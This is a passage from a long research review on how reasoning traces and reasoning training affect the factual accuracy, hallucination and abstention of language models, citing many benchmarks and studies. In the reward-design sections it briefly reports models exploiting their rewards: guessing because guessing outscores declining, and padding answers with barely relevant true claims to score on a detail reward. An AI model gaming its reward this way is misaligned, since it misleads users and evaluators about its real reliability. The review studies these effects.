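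More filler helped only up to a point. On SimpleQA-Verified, results improved up to about 2,048 tokens and declined from 4,096 onwards.

The content of the trace also matters. For these simple questions, traces rarely derive the answer and tend to list candidate answers and related facts. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract the facts from each trace. They removed any that repeated the question or gave away either the correct answer or the model's own wrong answer, then gave the remaining list to Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning off. The list recovered most of the gain in pass@k from reasoning and clearly beat filler of similar length. The model did better still with reasoning on and the list in place of the trace, and on EntityQuestions it matched the full trace with far less text.

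For example, when asked for the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning off, the model named the wrong man. With reasoning on, its trace listed the first ten kings. The researchers removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth and gave the model the rest of the trace, and it answered correctly. When they replaced the list with filler, it named the seventh king.

Such a list may still contain clues. Once a trace has reached the right answer, the facts that follow may well be about that answer, and they stay in the list even when the sentence linking the answer to the question is removed. In a stricter version, the researchers removed every fact that mentioned the answer. The shorter lists helped less, but still more than the filler.

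### False facts in the trace

A model that recalls related facts will sometimes recall false ones. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash check every fact extracted from the traces with web search, and called a trace clean if all its facts were correct.

| Share of answers that were correct | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| After a clean trace | 41.4% | 71.1% |
| After a trace with at least one false fact | 26.4% | 32.2% |

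The researchers instructed the checker to mark a fact as incorrect if it found no evidence, and as unknown only if the evidence was inconclusive. The checker therefore probably marked some true but obscure facts as incorrect.

Question difficulty may explain much of the gap, since a hard question can lead to both false facts and a wrong answer. The researchers therefore compared traces for the same question. They kept questions with at least ten clean traces and ten with a false fact, and dropped those the model always or never got right. For each remaining question, they plotted the share of correct answers after clean traces against the share after traces with a false fact.

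If false facts made no difference, the points would scatter around a line with a slope of 1. The fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 for SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions. On a line through zero with a slope of 0.84, 50% accuracy on a question after clean traces corresponds to 42% after traces with a false fact. That drop is much smaller than the gap in the table, so question difficulty probably explains most of the gap.

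Even this smaller effect may be partly an artifact, because shares based on as few as ten traces are noisy. If a question's clean traces do unusually well by chance, its other traces will tend to do less well, which pulls the slope below 1 even if false facts have no effect. The average difference between the two shares would be a better test.

A real difference still wouldn't prove that the false fact caused the wrong answer. Suppose a user asks who designed the Kell Bridge, and in one attempt the model favors the wrong engineer from the start. It may then write, falsely, that this engineer was working nearby in 1897, and name him as the designer. The initial preference produced both the false fact and the wrong answer, so deleting the fact might not change the answer. An experimenter could test this by changing only that fact and checking whether the answer changes.

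A system could check the facts in a reasoning trace to decide whether to trust its answer. In a simulation, drawing answers only from traces that contained facts raised accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9% to 30.2%, and requiring all of those facts to be correct raised it to 31.3%. On EntityQuestions, accuracy rose from 56.9% to 58.4% and then 59.8%. Having any facts in the trace, correct or not, accounted for about two-thirds of the total gain on SimpleQA-Verified and about half on EntityQuestions. The method also requires a web search for every fact, and a system that can search could usually look up the answer instead. The result is more useful for training, where developers could reward traces with correct facts.

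### When reasoning overturns a correct answer

A rise in overall accuracy can hide questions that a model answers correctly without reasoning but gets wrong with it. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares Qwen3's answers with and without reasoning on each question in TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. The net change below is calculated from the published shares.

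| Model size (weights) | Wrong without reasoning, right with it | Right without reasoning, wrong with it | Net change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 12.3% | 5.4% | +6.9 points |
| 4 billion | 12.2% | 5.8% | +6.3 points |
| 8 billion | 11.7% | 7.5% | +4.2 points |
| 14 billion | 10.5% | 6.8% | +3.7 points |
| 32 billion | 10.2% | 6.3% | +4.0 points |

Reasoning helped models of every size, but the 8-billion-parameter model got about one in seven of the questions it had answered correctly without reasoning wrong when it reasoned. On NQ_Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google, the same model changed 9.4% of its answers from wrong to right and 8.1% from right to wrong, so it gained little. On school-level maths problems, models of all sizes changed less than 2% from right to wrong. Wang and colleagues point out that a model can derive the steps of a maths problem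 from the problem itself, but it has to recall a fact, and thinking for longer doesn't create new evidence.

Some of these changes would happen even if reasoning had no effect, because the model picks words partly at random. If a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly with or without reasoning, it will go from right to wrong 24% of the time and from wrong to right another 24%. Comparing two runs without reasoning would show how many changes to expect by chance. Without that comparison, only the net change is clearly due to reasoning.

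The researchers also read traces from questions that were answered correctly without reasoning but wrongly with it. Asked which country administers Christmas Island, for example, Qwen3 correctly answered Australia without reasoning. With reasoning, it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom. The researchers often found signs of wavering in these traces, such as "But wait" and "but I'm getting confused". These phrases would be a useful warning only if they were less common in traces that end correctly, and the researchers don't make that comparison.

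They used the spoiled answers to design a training method called MARGO. This kind of reinforcement learning rewards an attempt for being better than the average attempt at the same question. Normally all the attempts include reasoning, so the comparison can't be used to detect that the model would have done better without it. In MARGO, six of the eight attempts include reasoning and two don't. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and correct formatting earns a small bonus.

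Suppose three of the six reasoning attempts are correct, as are both attempts without reasoning. The reasoning attempts average 0, but the whole group averages 0.25. Compared with that average, a correct reasoning attempt scores 0.75 instead of 1, and a wrong one scores −1.25 instead of −1. If both direct answers are wrong, the group average falls to −0.25, and correct reasoning scores 1.25. In general, before a final rescaling, a reasoning attempt with reward R gets

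(R − μ_T) + (1 − α)(μ_T − μ_N)

where μ_T and μ_N are the average rewards with and without reasoning, and α is the share of attempts that include reasoning, here 0.75.

Wang and colleagues used MARGO to train the models on TriviaQA questions that, over repeated attempts, they answered clearly better with reasoning either on or off. With reasoning on, average accuracy on six sets of factual questions rose from 22.8% to 25.5% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 27.6% to 29.6% for the 8-billion-parameter one. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same training questions reached 23.3% and 27.9%. When the training questions were chosen at random, MARGO gave the 4-billion-parameter model almost no improvement. A separate program that predicted from the question whether to switch reasoning on did worse than always leaving it on.

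Despite the paper's title, these results can't show whether the models gave fewer false answers. The grader counted "I don't know" as wrong, so a model that stopped declining and sometimes guessed correctly would also score higher. The reward has the same flaw OpenAI found in most benchmarks, since guessing can score higher than declining to answer but never lower.

### More correct answers and more errors

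When a model can decline, reasoning can raise its accuracy and its error rate together. In this invented example, a model answers 100 questions:

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, of attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 40 | 10 | 50 | 20% |
| Reasoning on | 49 | 31 | 20 | 39% |

With reasoning on, the model attempts 30 of the questions it had declined and gets 9 of them right. Accuracy rises by 9 points, but the number of wrong answers triples.

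Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) found a similar result for Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*. They ran several models on 800 SimpleQA questions with reasoning off (or minimal, for the GPT-5 models) and then with a small amount of it. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Correct, off → on | Wrong, off → on | Declined, off → on |
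|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 55.4% → 43.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 2.6% → 37.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 58.3% → 29.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | 39.5% → 27.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 19.1% → 66.7% |

With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered far more questions, but about two thirds of the additional answers were wrong. Qwen3-8B recalled nothing more but declined to answer much more often, which cut its errors by more than half. Reasoning can therefore make a model more or less likely to answer.

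Instructions also affect how willing a model is to answer. Zhao and colleagues told most models to answer only when sure, but they dropped that instruction for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 because both declined over 80% of the questions when given it. Claude's instructions also differed depending on whether reasoning was on, which makes its comparison less reliable.

A newer paper, *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026), tests 13 models with reasoning on and off. It includes 300 questions that no model should be able to answer, because they are about things added to the video game Minecraft after March 2025, later than the models' known training data. Without documents, reasoning made eight models significantly less likely to admit that they didn't know, and none more likely. The average drop was 14 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash admitted it on 45% of these questions without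 reasoning and 6.7% with it, while its score on 700 questions about older parts of the game rose from 23.8% to 38.5%. Qwen3 8B's rate of admitting it hardly changed, from 23% to 22.2%.

When models stopped admitting ignorance with reasoning switched on, they mostly denied that the thing in the question exists. For example, the game has since added copper horse armor, but a model that has never come across it may say there is no such item. Thakur and colleagues count this as a failure because a model can't infer from its own ignorance that something doesn't exist. Their finding about reasoning changes if denials count as declining to answer. The researchers also didn't warn the models that the game might contain newer items, and such a warning might have prevented some of the denials.

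### Longer reasoning

Once reasoning is on, more of it adds little accuracy. Zhao and colleagues had 14 reasoning models answer closed-book questions at several lengths of reasoning. They varied the length with a model's effort setting, if it had one, or with a limit on reasoning tokens. For some open models, they added the word "Wait" whenever the model would have stopped reasoning. Accuracy didn't rise consistently with longer reasoning for most models. o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting without becoming more accurate.

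Error rates changed more, rising for some models and falling for others. On SimpleQA, longer reasoning raised the share of wrong answers by 25 percentage points for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, and by more than 15 points for GPT-5 mini, but lowered it by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini.

To find out why, the researchers took the questions that a model got wrong at one reasoning length but not at the other, and checked whether its other response was correct or a refusal. Of the errors that Grok-3 mini avoided on SimpleQA by reasoning for longer, 93.1% became refusals and the rest became correct answers. Of the new errors that gpt-oss-20b made when it reasoned for longer, 95.0% were on questions it had declined at low effort. Most of the change in error rates therefore came from how often the models declined to answer, and very little came from better or worse recall. Taking the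 most common of 15 answers also reduced errors, again mainly because the models declined more often.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception on FRAMES, a set of questions that require several facts. When its reasoning limit rose from 256 to 512 tokens, 71.5% of the errors it avoided became correct answers. One question asks who would have been prime minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. The summary of the shorter trace ends at her new birth year, 1958, and the model guessed Harold Macmillan. With the higher limit, it had enough tokens to reach 1968 and correctly named Harold Wilson.

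The researchers found a pattern in gpt-oss-20b's traces that they compare to confirmation bias. When asked when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of the AI association AAAI, the model at low effort considered several years and declined to answer. At high effort, it suggested 2005 among other years, then wrote that it recalled a list of fellows with his name under 2005, and gave that year as its answer. The correct year is 1993. The model had no list to consult, so repeating the guess added no evidence, but its wording became steadily more confident.

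Zhao and colleagues report that the wrong answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through the trace at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. But the high-effort traces were more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer probably appeared after more text than it did at low effort. The percentage fell mainly because the model kept writing for a long time after it had come up with the answer.

Later results suggest that longer reasoning doesn't always increase errors. In *PhantomBench*, gpt-oss-20b gave fewer false answers about rare and invented concepts at medium reasoning effort than at low. The largest test so far, in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026), used 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, most of them obscure. The table gives results for questions in Arabic. The figures for gpt-oss-120B, the larger version of OpenAI's open model, come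 from a subset of the facts.

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Reasoning tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B, reasoning off | 8.5% | 90.3% | 1.1% | 0 |
| Gemma 4 12B, reasoning on | 11.9% | 87.8% | 0.3% | 1,006 |
| gpt-oss-120B, low effort | 17.9% | 80.8% | 1.3% | 82 |
| gpt-oss-120B, medium effort | 21.6% | 75.9% | 2.5% | 370 |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 23.8% | 73.6% | 2.6% | 1,499 |

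Here errors fell as reasoning grew longer. This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding that reasoning can turn refusals into wrong answers, because these models almost never declined to answer. The results for high effort are somewhat too favorable, because nearly half of gpt-oss-120B's attempts at that setting ran out of tokens mid-trace, and the table leaves out the questions on which this happened most.

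Claude Fable 5.2, one of the newest commercial models, also gained little on AA-Omniscience between its high and maximum effort settings, though that comparison doesn't include a run with reasoning off.

Zhao and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why more reasoning can't keep improving accuracy. Let A be the correct answer to a question c, p̂ the trained model, T everything the model writes and R its final answer. Without a source, information about A can reach R only through the model and the text it writes, so

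I(A; R | c) ≤ I(A; T | c) ≤ I(A; p̂ | c)

where I measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. However long the model reasons, its answer can't contain more information about the truth than its weights do. If there are m equally likely answers and the weights hold I bits about the correct one, the model fails with a probability of at least

1 − (I + 1) / log₂ m

For a birthday that never appeared in training, I is 0 and m is 365, so the model must fail at least 88% of the time. (Declining counts as failing here. The bound is also loose, since a blind guess at a birthday fails even more often.)

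The proof sets no useful limit for facts that the model has stored, and a trace can help with those. The strongest models had stored most of the WikiProfile facts. The models tested on the Arabic facts probably hadn't stored most of them. Aijaz and colleagues label a fact unknown if at most one of a model's eight attempts is correct. For every model, at least two thirds of the facts were unknown in each language, and for 91–98% of those facts the correct answer didn't appear in any attempt.

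Two of the three models with reasoning produced about twice as many reasoning tokens on unknown facts as on known ones. Gemma 4 12B, for example, averaged 1,062 tokens on unknown facts and 561 on known ones. In those two models, an unusually long trace on a simple factual question therefore suggests that the model may lack the fact.

Aijaz and colleagues suggest checking whether a model knows a fact before having it reason. In their simulation, Gemma 4 12B answered once without reasoning and was allowed to answer again only if that first answer was correct. Wrong answers fell from 90.3% to 1.6% of all questions, while correct answers fell from 8.5% to 6.9%. But the simulation used the answer key to judge the first answer, which no real system could do for a new question. A more realistic option is a classifier they trained on the model's internal activity before it begins to answer. Given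 one known and one unknown fact, the classifier ranked them correctly 92% of the time, though they tested it only on clear cases, half known and half unknown.

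## Models trained to reason compared with models that are not

Switching a model's reasoning on and off doesn't change its weights, so experiments that do this can't show how training a model to reason affects its factual accuracy. Developers make a reasoning model by training an existing model further, mostly on mathematics, code and logic. This may change which facts the model can recall and how readily it guesses. Researchers often state that reasoning models make more factual errors as a result, but the comparisons behind this claim have produced conflicting results, sometimes for the same two models.

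### Where the claim came from

The best-known figures come from the system card, or safety report, for the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI, 2025). It includes results on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. The row for unanswered questions is calculated by assuming that the published rates are shares of all questions.

| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, correct | 47% | 59% | 36% |
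| PersonQA, wrong | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| PersonQA, unanswered | 37% | 8% | 16% |
| SimpleQA, correct | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA, wrong | 44% | 51% | 79% |

On PersonQA, o3 gave about twice as many wrong answers as the older o1. But all the models in the table are reasoning models, including o1, so it offers no comparison with models not trained to reason. OpenAI expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models know less. It explained o3's result by saying that o3 makes more claims overall, and therefore more correct ones and more false ones. The figures fit this explanation. o3 answered 92% of the questions and o1 answered 63%. Of the 29-point difference, 12 points were additional correct answers and 17 were wrong ones.

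Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, doubted that the result deserved dozens of headlines. He also pointed out that PersonQA is internal to OpenAI, which seemed to have shared no further details about it.

The Chinese company DeepSeek had reported the opposite three months earlier, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its reasoning model R1 beat V3, a non-reasoning model with the same base, on SimpleQA. The same passage, reprinted on ArthurChiao's blog, reports that o1 likewise beat the non-reasoning GPT-4o. However, a table of DeepSeek's results in Vector Institute's *deepseek r1* shows that R1 did worse than V3 on a Chinese version of SimpleQA.

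### One pair of models on seven tests

Three other teams have since compared R1 with V3:

- Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, used short closed-book questions. (This is a different team from the one behind ReAct.)
- Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a study from Meta, checked the separate claims in long answers.
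- Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, used three tests of hallucination. In TruthfulQA and HalluQA, another model judges whether an answer is truthful. In HaluEval, the tested model has to pick the correct one of two answers.

| Test | What the score counts | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (Yao and colleagues) | Correct answers | 23.8% | 28.5% |
| TriviaQA (Yao and colleagues) | Correct answers | 76.8% | 79.0% |
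| Chinese SimpleQA (DeepSeek) | Correct answers | 68.0% | 63.7% |
| Six sets of long answers (Chen and colleagues) | Supported claims | 55.0% | 44.7% |
| TruthfulQA (Li and Ng) | Truthful answers | 53.0% | 45.2% |
| HalluQA (Li and Ng) | Truthful answers | 59.1% | 51.1% |
| HaluEval (Li and Ng) | Correct choices | 70.6% | 51.8% |

R1 did better on two tests and worse on five. The two tests where it did better have single-fact questions and penalize a wrong answer no more than a refusal, which favors a model that guesses more. In a long answer, the number of claims also depends on the model, and each claim can be wrong.

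Some of the HaluEval scores are too low to measure knowledge. Random guessing would score about 50%, but the reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 29.6% and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output scored 11.6%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which isn't a reasoning model, scored 38.4%. Many of these models' responses probably contained no usable choice and were counted as errors.

Li and Ng also read 200 HaluEval cases that V3 got right and R1 got wrong, and traced most of the errors to false reasoning steps. They didn't do the same for cases that only R1 got right, so the sample can't show whether reasoning hurt more often than it helped. In the same study, however, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 beat GPT-4o on all three tests, by 2.9 to 7.6 points.

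### Differences between training recipes

Yao and colleagues compared 12 reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts and grouped the reasoning models by training method. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example traces, often written by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, it learns from its own successful attempts. The table gives the range of changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

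| Training | Pairs | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 4 | +0.6 to +4.7 | +2.2 to +4.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 3 | −3.8 to +0.6 | −29.9 to −5.6 |
| Fine-tuning only | 5 | −5.0 to +0.1 | −16.0 to +1.7 |

All four models with both kinds of training improved on both tests, and most of the others got worse on at least one. Later papers often omit this distinction. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites the study among those "consistently finding" more hallucination in reasoning models, and *PhantomBench* cites it in much the same way.

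The pattern doesn't prove that combining the methods caused the improvement. Yao and colleagues trained no models themselves, and the models differ in other ways. After R1's first round of reinforcement learning, for example, DeepSeek retrained the base model on a mixture that included ordinary factual questions, then ran a second round aimed partly at making it helpful and harmless. R1 may have improved because of those factual questions. The models trained only with reinforcement learning came from projects that mostly aimed at formal problems such as mathematics. One of the four improved pairs, Qwen3-32B, is a single model with its reasoning switched on and off, so that pair isn't evidence about training.

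Some of the worst declines occur because models fail to finish answering, rather than because they have lost knowledge. DeepMath-Zero, which was trained only with reinforcement learning, was asked for a line from the series *House of the Dragon* and repeated the same false quotation until it ran out of space, without ever giving an answer. A judge model found such loops in 14.7% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong outputs on TriviaQA, or almost 10% of all the questions. The loops could therefore account for up to about half of its 20-point drop.

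Answer–trace mismatches added a little more. They occurred in 4.3% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong outputs, compared with 1.0% for GLM-4-Z1-32B, which had both kinds of training. In one mismatch, a model settled in its trace on Freddie Keppard as the founder of the Red Hot Peppers and then answered "Fred Hager". (The paper gives Keppard as the correct answer, but the founder was Jelly Roll Morton.)

The study reports only accuracy, so it counts a loop, a refusal and a confident falsehood the same way. Its title refers to hallucination, but its results show only which models gave fewer correct answers.

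Yao and colleagues also tested whether heavy retraining overwrites facts. GLM-4-Z1-32B's weights had changed on average almost 300 times as much as DeepMath-Zero's, yet its accuracy rose while DeepMath-Zero's fell. The amount of change therefore doesn't explain the losses, although the two models started from different base models.

Training also affected how well repeated attempts reveal errors. The researchers asked each TriviaQA question ten times and measured the model's confidence as the share of attempts that gave the most common answer. They then calculated the average gap between confidence and accuracy, where zero is ideal. The gap fell from 0.146 to 0.12 for GLM-4-Z1-32B, but it rose by 0.042 to 0.156 for DeepMath-Zero and by 0.073 to 0.183 for Qwen3-14B, which had only fine-tuning. With the last two models, a user who repeats a question can rely less on agreement among the answers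 than before the training.

### Long answers

Chen and colleagues used a program called VeriScore, which splits an answer into claims, searches Google for each one and has a language model decide whether the results support it. An answer's precision is the fraction of its claims that are supported. The researchers also had GPT-4o choose between each reasoning model's answers and its counterpart's. The table gives averages over six sets of questions, which include requests for biographies and real questions from chatbot users.

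| | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.4% | 21.9 | – |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 38.3% | 27.3 | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.0% | 30.7 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 44.7% | 27.0 | 55% |

QwQ-32B gave more information and made more errors. On LongFact, one of the six sets, its answers contained about 43 supported claims instead of 34, but its lower precision implies roughly 33 unsupported claims instead of 12. A reader who wants as much correct information as possible and can check it might still prefer QwQ. R1 doesn't have this advantage, because it gave fewer supported claims than V3 and also had lower precision.

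GPT-4o preferred the less precise answers in both pairs. A developer who relied on such preferences could unknowingly train a model to make more unsupported claims.

VeriScore measures whether search results support a claim, not whether the claim is true. If reasoning models add more obscure details, more of their true claims will lack support in the search results, and the gap in false claims will be smaller than the gap in precision. Chen and colleagues did not have people check the verdicts, because of the cost.

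### Questions about things that don't exist

There are no facts about an invented thing, so questions about one test only whether a model abstains. *PhantomBench* has 62,411 invented names and terms. Its creators recombined parts of real ones, then searched billions of documents to remove any that already existed. One is the "Delta Air train crash", which Gemma 3 12B placed in North Tarrytown, New York. An answer counts as a hallucination if the model doesn't abstain. The table gives hallucination rates for invented events, places and creative works.

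| | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort (reasoning) | 4.7% | 61.5% | 56.2% | 80.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort (reasoning) | 3.9% | 57.7% | 38.0% | 67.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (reasoning) | 15.2% | 66.8% | 48.5% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4% | 7.9% | 1.3% | 3.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 86.0% | 77.3% | 85.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8.7% | 18.9% | 10.8% | 21.6% |
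| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9.0% | 30.8% | 14.3% | 27.7% |

The reasoning models usually recognized that a name was invented when asked directly whether it existed. When a question presupposed that the name was real, they hallucinated more than most of the non-reasoning models, although one non-reasoning model, Gemma 3 12B, hallucinated more than any of the reasoning models.

None of the reasoning models has a non-reasoning counterpart in the benchmark, so differences in size and general training may explain much of the gap. The DeepSeek model has 32 billion weights, while most of the non-reasoning models have 7 to 12 billion. Size alone can matter a great deal, as when Qwen3's rate on the "where" questions rose from 16.1% at 14 billion weights to 43.1% at 32 billion. Llama 3.1 8B's low rates also make it look better than it is, because it often declines to answer questions about real things too.

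Error rates for gpt-oss-20b fell on all four questions when its reasoning effort went from low to medium. They should have risen if reasoning itself caused the errors. But the rates cover only attempts that reached an answer, and at medium effort the model often ran out of tokens first. It may have run out most often on the questions it would have got wrong.

The two Gemini models, both from 2026, still described invented things in up to 31% of cases. The benchmark groups them as proprietary models and does not separate reasoning models from non-reasoning ones, so its results don't show whether reasoning contributes to the problem.

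### Rewards for the final answer

Several researchers blame the rewards used in training. Reinforcement learning for mathematics usually gives one point for a correct final answer and nothing otherwise. Applied to the question of when the Kell Bridge opened, this would work as follows:

| Attempt | Reward |
|---|---|
| True steps, then "1904" | 1 |
| A false claim about the opening ceremony, then "1904" | 1 |
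| "I can't recall the date" | 0 |
| "1907" | 0 |

False steps go unpunished whenever the answer is right, and guessing pays, just as it does on benchmarks that give no credit for declining.

Li and Ng add a mathematical argument. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p. In a simple version of this training, an attempt changes the model by some amount g if it is correct and by nothing if it is wrong. The average change is pg and its standard deviation is g√(p(1 − p)), so the noise relative to the signal is

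√((1 − p)/p)

This ratio is 1 at p = 50% and about 10 at p = 1%, so training on hard questions makes rare, erratic jumps. (When p is small, the variance is high only relative to the average, although the paper calls it extremely high.) Li and Ng also argue that the model has to keep trying varied answers to find the rare correct ones, and that more variety brings more false statements. Finally, a model that always gives the same wrong answer never earns a reward, so training does not push it to change.

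The first and last points explain why this training may fail to remove errors but not why it would add new ones, since a model stuck on a wrong answer was already wrong. The argument about guessing does predict new errors, on questions the model would previously have declined to answer. The PersonQA results show this pattern. *PhantomBench* also cites AbstentionBench, a test by Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in which training models to reason made them worse at abstaining.

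Training models to reason doesn't necessarily have this effect, since gpt-5-thinking-mini often declines to answer. Yu and colleagues find that several studies support the idea that rewards favor answering, but that the decisive experiment is missing. It would involve training copies of one model with different rewards but the same data, computing budget and tests, and repeating the whole procedure several times.

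### Rewards for factual accuracy

If the reward is the problem, a better one should help, and two of the teams tried this. Li and Ng reward every sentence of the trace as well as the answer. An entailment checker compares the sentence with a Wikipedia passage and gives it 1 if the passage supports it, −1 if the passage contradicts it and 0 otherwise. For a trace of N sentences, the total is

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) + (sum of the sentence scores) / N

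If the answer is correct and the reasoning before it has two supported sentences, one neutral sentence and one contradicted sentence, the reward is 1 + (1 + 1 + 0 − 1)/4 = 1.25. The method also makes a contradicted sentence less likely even if the attempt succeeded, and a supported one more likely even if the attempt failed. This addresses the problem Atmakuru and Goyal found, that training reinforces false facts from successful traces.

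Li and Ng trained Qwen2.5-7B on 8,000 maths problems and 2,000 factual questions that came with Wikipedia passages. Its score rose from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA, from 48% to 83% on HaluEval, and from 35.7% to 75.5% on a set of competition maths problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same questions produced lower scores on HaluEval and the maths problems, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the gains. However, the part of the reward for the answer itself is the same for a wrong answer and a refusal, so it gives the model no incentive to stop guessing.

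Chen and colleagues designed a reward for long answers, where no answer key exists:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB

F is again the number of supported claims, and T is the total number of claims. B is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to the original model's answer, and 0 otherwise. λ is the weight on detail, and μ is the weight on relevance. The first term alone would favor cautious answers, because ten supported claims out of ten score 10/11, or 0.91, while 40 out of 50 score only 40/51, or 0.78. But rewarding detail lets a model raise its score with correct but irrelevant claims. When asked who Leon Wildes is, one model said that he is an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

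The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to reason with several versions of this reward:

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |

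The version with precision and detail had the best factual scores and the least useful answers, because it padded them with true but barely relevant statements. The version with precision and relevance halved its unsupported claims and made more supported ones, and GPT-4o still slightly preferred its answers to the original model's.

Both studies produced reasoning models that did better on factual tests than the models they started from, so learning to reason needn't make a model less factual. Neither study shows that the reasoning caused the improvement. To show that, Chen and colleagues would have to train another copy of their model with the same reward but no reasoning trace. They also used VeriScore for both the reward and the final scores, although they ran it with different language models in training and in testing. The model may partly have learned to write claims that VeriScore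 accepts.

### A test that would settle the question

When a developer turns V3's base into R1, the training data, the rewards and the length and detail of the answers all change together. If R1 then makes more errors, any of these could be the reason. Yu and colleagues therefore propose a stricter test, which asks whether one specified change improves a model's reasoning and also makes it less factual. Let ΔR be the change in a score for reasoning ability and ΔF the change in a score for factual reliability, with higher scores better on both. The result D is

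D = 1 if ΔR > δ_R and ΔF < −δ_F, and otherwise D = 0

The margins δ_R and δ_F are the smallest gain and loss that would matter, and the researchers have to choose them in advance. Both changes must also exceed their margins after allowing for statistical uncertainty. With a margin of 2 points, a measured loss of 5 points in factual reliability wouldn't be enough if the true loss could plausibly be only 1 point.

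An experiment on reasoning training has to start every version from the same model and keep the other training choices fixed. An experiment on reasoning effort has to use the same weights and the same settings apart from effort. Both need the same questions and graders for every version. A longer trace doesn't necessarily mean better reasoning, so researchers have to measure reasoning ability separately from trace length.

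Comparing R1 with V3 shows why the models need to be matched. In Li and Ng's results, R1 scored 7.1 points higher than V3 on competition maths and 7.8 points lower on TruthfulQA. With margins of 2 points, D would be 1. If SimpleQA replaced TruthfulQA as the measure of factual reliability, ΔF would be +4.7 in Yao and colleagues' result, and D would be 0. Neither result would pass the test, because R1 and V3 differ in too many ways besides reasoning training.

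Yu and colleagues examined 58 sources that might contain such a result, 34 from their own survey and 24 from further searches, and none met the criteria. Nor did any source qualify when they dropped the requirements for margins and statistical uncertainty. The studies failed for different reasons:

- Yao and colleagues compared 12 separately trained systems and set no separate threshold for reasoning ability.
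- Chen and colleagues' comparison of existing models involved different weights and different amounts of detail.
- Li and Ng changed the training for reasoning and the training for factual accuracy together.
- Experiments that varied the length of reasoning in one model counted tokens instead of measuring ability.

The review therefore found no proof that improving reasoning reduces factual accuracy, but didn't rule it out. Most of the studies weren't designed to meet the criteria, so their failure to meet them is weak evidence against the effect. The review also counted sources rather than experiments, and Yu and colleagues selected those sources instead of surveying the whole field.

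Someone choosing between two finished models doesn't need to know which part of the training caused a difference. If R1's long answers contain more unsupported claims than V3's, that is reason enough to check them more carefully. A developer needs to know the cause to decide whether to change the rewards, add factual questions to the training data or make the answers shorter.

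## What reasoning changes when the source is supplied

If a model's input includes the council notice that gives the Kell Bridge's weight limit as 18 tonnes, the model doesn't need a reasoning trace to recall the limit. A trace can still make the answer better or worse.

Reasoning can help a model check what it has read. Suppose a driver asks which weight limit is in force, and the model is given a notice saying that an engineer recommended 12 tonnes but the council set 18. If the model writes out these facts and the question before answering, it is less likely to confuse the two figures. But it can also write things that aren't in the notice. It might reason that councils usually fine drivers who ignore a limit, and that trucks over 18 tonnes therefore face a fine. It may then repeat this in its answer as if the notice supported it.

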